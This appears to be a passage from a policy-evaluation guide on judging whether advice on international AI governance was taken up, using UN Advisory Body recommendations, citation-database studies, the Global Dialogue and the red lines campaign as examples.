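After the decision, the adviser can compare the body's texts from before and after the advice. The best evidence of uptake is a distinctive feature of the advice that appears only in the later text, such as an unusual term, a deadline or an odd combination of tasks. The earlier text is needed to check whether an idea predated the advice. Someone who compared only the Advisory Body's final report with the finished Global Digital Compact would credit the report with the scientific panel, but governments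 had already been negotiating over a panel for five months when the report came out.

A comparison can also show that advice was not taken up. According to CADE, civil society groups asked the co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue to include "red lines" in their summary, including bans on social scoring and manipulative AI design. None of the four areas of convergence the co-chairs listed contains a ban. The groups should still search the rest of the summary, since co-chairs sometimes record a request as one participant's view.

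Texts rarely show why somebody changed them, so the adviser should interview the drafters while they still remember and before they move to other posts. The adviser should ask where a paragraph came from before mentioning the advice, because few diplomats will tell an adviser that nobody read the paper. The adviser should also interview at least one official who opposed the idea. Accounts may still conflict, as when UN officials disagreed about whether a science-fiction novel had influenced *Our Common Agenda*.

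### Whether it would have happened anyway

The hardest step is working out what governments would have done without the advice. Other advisers may have asked for the same thing, or an accident may have persuaded advisers and governments at the same time. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI as early as 2018, so even the Advisory Body did not originate the idea.

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should count. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that the advice made a difference. Let *a* be the chance of finding the evidence if the advice did make a difference, and *b* the chance of finding it if it did not. The revised probability is

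*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose *p* is 20%, and the resolution contains a reporting format that experts must update every year, just as the adviser proposed. If that provision had a 60% chance of appearing with the adviser's influence and a 10% chance without it (*b*), the revised probability is 60%. If instead the resolution only calls for "international cooperation on AI incidents", which had a 95% chance of appearing with the adviser's influence and a 90% chance without it, the revised probability is 21%, so the adviser has learned almost nothing. These numbers are illustrative. An adviser will be tempted to choose a low *b*, so asking a rival organisation to estimate it would help.

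### What citation databases show

Universities and donors often want a numerical measure of uptake, usually a count of the policy documents that cite the research. The main source for these counts is Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025 and found a detectable reference to academic research in only 7.7% of them. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for those of intergovernmental bodies and 31.0% for those of think tanks.

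A missing citation is weak evidence that nobody used the research. Documents about politics and law were less likely to cite research than documents about health or the economy. UN resolutions normally refer to earlier resolutions, so a study that persuaded a resolution's co-facilitators would probably not be cited in the text. Murat and colleagues suggest interviewing policymakers, partly because officials may consult evidence without citing it.

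The database also records citations of some advisers' work more reliably than others'. Overton's software identifies academic references by matching them with a register of published research. It works best on Western reference styles and is more likely to miss references in Japanese or Chinese, or local studies without a digital identifier. English-language documents make up 67.1% of the index but supply 83.3% of the academic references, and 40% of the documents come from the United States. An adviser who helped a ministry in Nairobi may therefore look less influential than one whom a Washington think tank cited in a footnote. That footnote counts as a policy citation even if another campaigner wrote it and no official read the report.

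*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) links 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental bodies between 2015 and 2023 to the papers' authors. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the cited authors accounted for 30% of the cited papers. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the cited authors accounted for the same share, and the leading authors had no clear core of collaborators. AI may therefore be more open to newcomers than climate science, at least for now.

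Asatani and colleagues also tested whether an author's standing matters. They took 2,450 climate-modelling papers by the most policy-cited scientists and paired each with another author's paper on a very similar subject. Intergovernmental bodies had cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. The gap may reflect the scientists' closeness to policymakers, since many had written for the IPCC. It may also reflect better papers, because the researchers matched the papers by subject but not by quality. A high citation count may therefore depend as much on who wrote a paper as on its content.

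Some researchers follow longer citation chains, in which a policy document cites a paper that cites another paper. Information Matters' *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (2025) applies this method to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document. Long chains prove little about influence because they reach most papers. Intergovernmental bodies had directly cited only 0.71% of the papers published since 2015, but citation chains connected these bodies to 93.3%.

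A citation search is still a practical way to find people to interview. It can show which OECD office cited a study of AI incidents, and the adviser can then ask that office how it used the study. Among papers that get cited in policy documents, the first such citation comes after one to two years on average, so a search after six months would be premature. The search also takes more time than a donor may expect. Staff at the UN University spent several weeks tracing their own research with Overton and had to invent workarounds.

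### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

The table grades the Advisory Body's proposals of September 2024 by the highest level each had reached in late 2026.

| Recommendation | State in late 2026 | Highest level | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 members, one report and one brief | Action | Any duty on governments to respond |
| Policy dialogue | One meeting held, the next due in May 2027 | Action | A second meeting each year, and the sharing of incidents |
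| Standards exchange | A public database | Action | A forum for judging standards and finding gaps |
| Capacity network | 27 centres in five regions | Action | Results, as opposed to a count of centres |
| Global fund | A target of about $3 billion | Mandate, but only to develop financing options | Donors |
| Data framework | A working group on data governance in general | Mandate, but for broader talks | The framework |
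| AI office | An office for all digital technology | Action | A focus on AI |

The standards exchange was the quickest to start. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that ITU and the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, proposed a database in October 2024. They launched it on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870 items, but that figure includes related publications and standards still under development. In a briefing for its member states, ITU listed training based on the standards as "coming in 2026". The Advisory Body had also wanted the exchange to evaluate standards and identify gaps, which a database alone does not do.

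António Guterres gave the figure of 27 centres in his Bridgetown speech, according to WAM (2026). That figure does not show how many officials the centres have trained or whether any government can now test an AI system that it could not test before. Governments used the Compact to ask a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data, which is to report to the General Assembly.

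Governments turned the existing office of the UN's technology envoy into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, led by Amandeep Singh Gill, instead of creating a separate AI office. AI is a large part of the office's work, which includes coordinating the Panel's secretariat, but it also deals with other technologies.

Having five of seven recommendations graded as taken up is a remarkable result for a temporary committee, though the grades are generous. They also show what happened to the ideas, not how much the Advisory Body influenced them. For example, the three standards organisations already worked together, ITU presents the database as support for the Compact, and the technology envoy already had an office. The Advisory Body's best claim to influence is on the Panel and the Dialogue, because its interim report came out about three months before the first draft of the Compact.

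The proposals that moved fastest needed the least from governments. Standards organisations could build a database with their own staff, while the fund needs somebody to contribute money. An adviser on incident reporting should likewise expect a common reporting format, which the OECD's experts can write, to move faster than a proposal for a paid UN team to circulate the lessons.

### Speeches and decisions

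Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. That is about 70% of the UN's members, and this much interest makes it easier for a diplomat to get permission to work on AI.

The count is weak evidence of what those governments want. Global Issues describes all 135 leaders as raising "concerns over AI", while Gill said only that they had mentioned AI, including its risks. President Trump, one of the speakers, said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Gill did not explain how the speeches were counted, so an adviser who relies on the trend should read a sample of the speeches.

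States' support falls quickly as the commitment asked of them grows. According to Head Topics, 32 states had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI by the time of the Bridgetown summit, and 17 had endorsed the Paris Call. Both texts are voluntary. By then, no government had publicly pledged money to the global fund.

More attention to AI has not so far produced more decisions. Governments created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, a month before the session in which about 50 countries mentioned AI. By early December 2026, after 135 countries had mentioned it, the General Assembly had created nothing comparable. The speeches may still lead to decisions in 2027, but using them to measure progress would have wrongly ranked 2026 above 2025.

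### What the first Global Dialogue produced

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue had expressed high hopes for it. According to IT-Online, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said it should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", referring to the 1945 conference where governments wrote the UN Charter. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that Egriselda López of El Salvador described a process meant to produce tangible outcomes.

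The outcome was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs published in their own names on 8 September, two months after the meeting. They reported broad agreement on general aims but acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation notes. The meeting failed by the standard of San Francisco, because governments had not agreed on which AI problems the UN should deal with, which should come first, or who should do the work.

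That standard was unrealistic for a two-day meeting with no mandate to negotiate, and the Dialogue was more successful at bringing governments into the discussion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, which included more than 60 ministers. According to the Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI. Even attendance is hard to measure. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200, perhaps because they counted different groups.

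The meeting counts as action on the Advisory Body's proposal for a policy dialogue. Proposals submitted to the meeting itself got a mention at best, because nobody there could adopt anything. Costa Rica's request for interoperable incident reporting has been mentioned in this way. It can get further in 2027, when the new co-chairs have to seek common understandings among governments.

### The red lines deadline

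The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is easier to grade than most campaigns. Its organisers launched it during the General Assembly in September 2025 to urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow. The agreement should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

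By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and no negotiation under way could produce one by the deadline. The nearest thing was the Finnish and Norwegian call, which came a year after the campaign began and, as Hindustan Times points out, made no test compulsory. The hosts at Bridgetown only called for discussions to begin.

The campaign has done better at framing. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The Global South Alliance also asked the Dialogue for red lines. The campaign may have helped spread the term, but the EU had banned certain uses of AI well before the campaign began, and the July attack on Hugging Face would have increased interest in limits anyway.

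The organisers could claim more results than the campaign produced, because they do not endorse any particular red line and their examples include two that they describe as already agreed: human control over nuclear weapons, accepted by the United States and China, and a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, adopted by UNESCO's members. Both agreements came before the campaign and would have happened without it, so they should not count as its results.

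The campaign's 15-month deadline for an agreement on red lines was never likely to be met, given that governments needed 11 months just to settle the terms of an advisory panel with no power over anyone. Supporters could reasonably defend the date as a slogan that conveyed urgency, since a campaign for an agreement "in due course" would have attracted little support. But the organisers also needed a private forecast. Had they predicted "framing by the end of 2026, adopted text in 2027", they would have known they were roughly on course. Without a forecast, they must explain in January why a demand backed by 15 laureates went unmet, and governments that dislike red lines can say that the world had its chance to agree on them.

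### Three signs of failure

Advice can stall even when everyone is polite about it. The table lists three common signs that advice has stalled, and when the adviser should stop trying the same approach.

| Sign | Example | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mention without a mandate | Most of the 135 speeches | Send the delegation a sentence that gives a named official a task | After a full negotiation in which no government proposes it |
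| A mandate without money | The options for a global fund | Cut the task to what one existing team can do, and ask a few donors to pay for the first year | When the cheapest useful version still has no donor after a year |
| A report that nobody must answer | The Panel's brief on AI agents | Ask a sponsor to request written replies from governments by a set date | After two yearly reports without a reply |

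When their advice gets no response, researchers often write a longer report. This seldom helps in these cases, because a government has yet to make a decision. A delegation that mentioned AI incidents in a speech already accepts that they matter, and more evidence won't help its diplomats decide what to propose.

Cutting a task down is risky because governments may leave it that way. The incident scheme could begin by sending lessons only to national cybersecurity teams, in English, at little cost. But many of the poorest countries have no such team, so this version would leave out the people with the greatest need. The adviser should therefore ask that the text setting up the smaller scheme also give a date for its first expansion.

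A right to a reply is valuable because recipients cannot stay silent and any refusal is on record. UN organisations, for example, have to say whether they accept the recommendations of the Joint Inspection Unit. Governments can question the Panel's co-chairs but do not have to answer the Panel. For the incident scheme, the sponsor could ask each government to state each year whether it has named an office and, if not, why not.

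### Tests for the incident-reporting proposal

An adviser could set the following tests in December 2026. The percentages are illustrative, and each is conditional on the scheme having passed the test above it.

| By | Level | Test | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Mention | Costa Rica or Kenya raises incidents and near misses with the co-chairs of the Dialogue | 80% |
| End of May 2027 | Adopted text | The common understandings include learning from both | 50% |
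| End of September 2027 | Mandate | Governments ask the Secretary-General to circulate lessons | 40% |
| End of December 2027 | Money | Donors have pledged $1 million for the first year | 60% |
| 31 March 2028 | Action | 30 governments have named an office, including at least one whose companies develop frontier AI | 50% |
| September 2029 | Action | An organisation in another country can name a safeguard it changed because of a circulated lesson | 50% |

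Framing has no row in the table because nobody could date a change in how governments see a problem. The last test is whether a safeguard changed, because the number of reports can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

None of the individual chances looks hopeless, but together they give

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.4%

The chance of reaching a mandate is 16%. The true figures may be higher, because a sponsor can miss one test and still pass a later one, for example by going straight to the review of the Compact. Still, donors should see this calculation before they pay for the work. They would then know that the scheme is unlikely to succeed, though it may be worth a modest budget if a working scheme would prevent large losses. They would also know that stopping at adopted text would not mean the adviser had done badly.

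If governments create a scheme, the adviser will find it hard to claim credit. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call and of the Paris Call have already asked for incident sharing, and Britain wants it in the Manchester Compact. Gill mentioned near misses in his interview with Goldberg, and Guterres mentioned them at Bridgetown, so the words "near misses" in a 2027 resolution will be weak evidence of one adviser's influence. The use of existing offices, the yearly update of the format and the report due at the 84th session are more distinctive, so the adviser should record them now and look for them later.

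The adviser needs to know whose idea the scheme was to decide where to spend the next year, although the idea's origin doesn't matter to a hospital that avoids an attack. If drafters in New York say that they took the annex from the OECD and never opened the policy brief, the adviser should put more time into the OECD's expert group and less into briefs.
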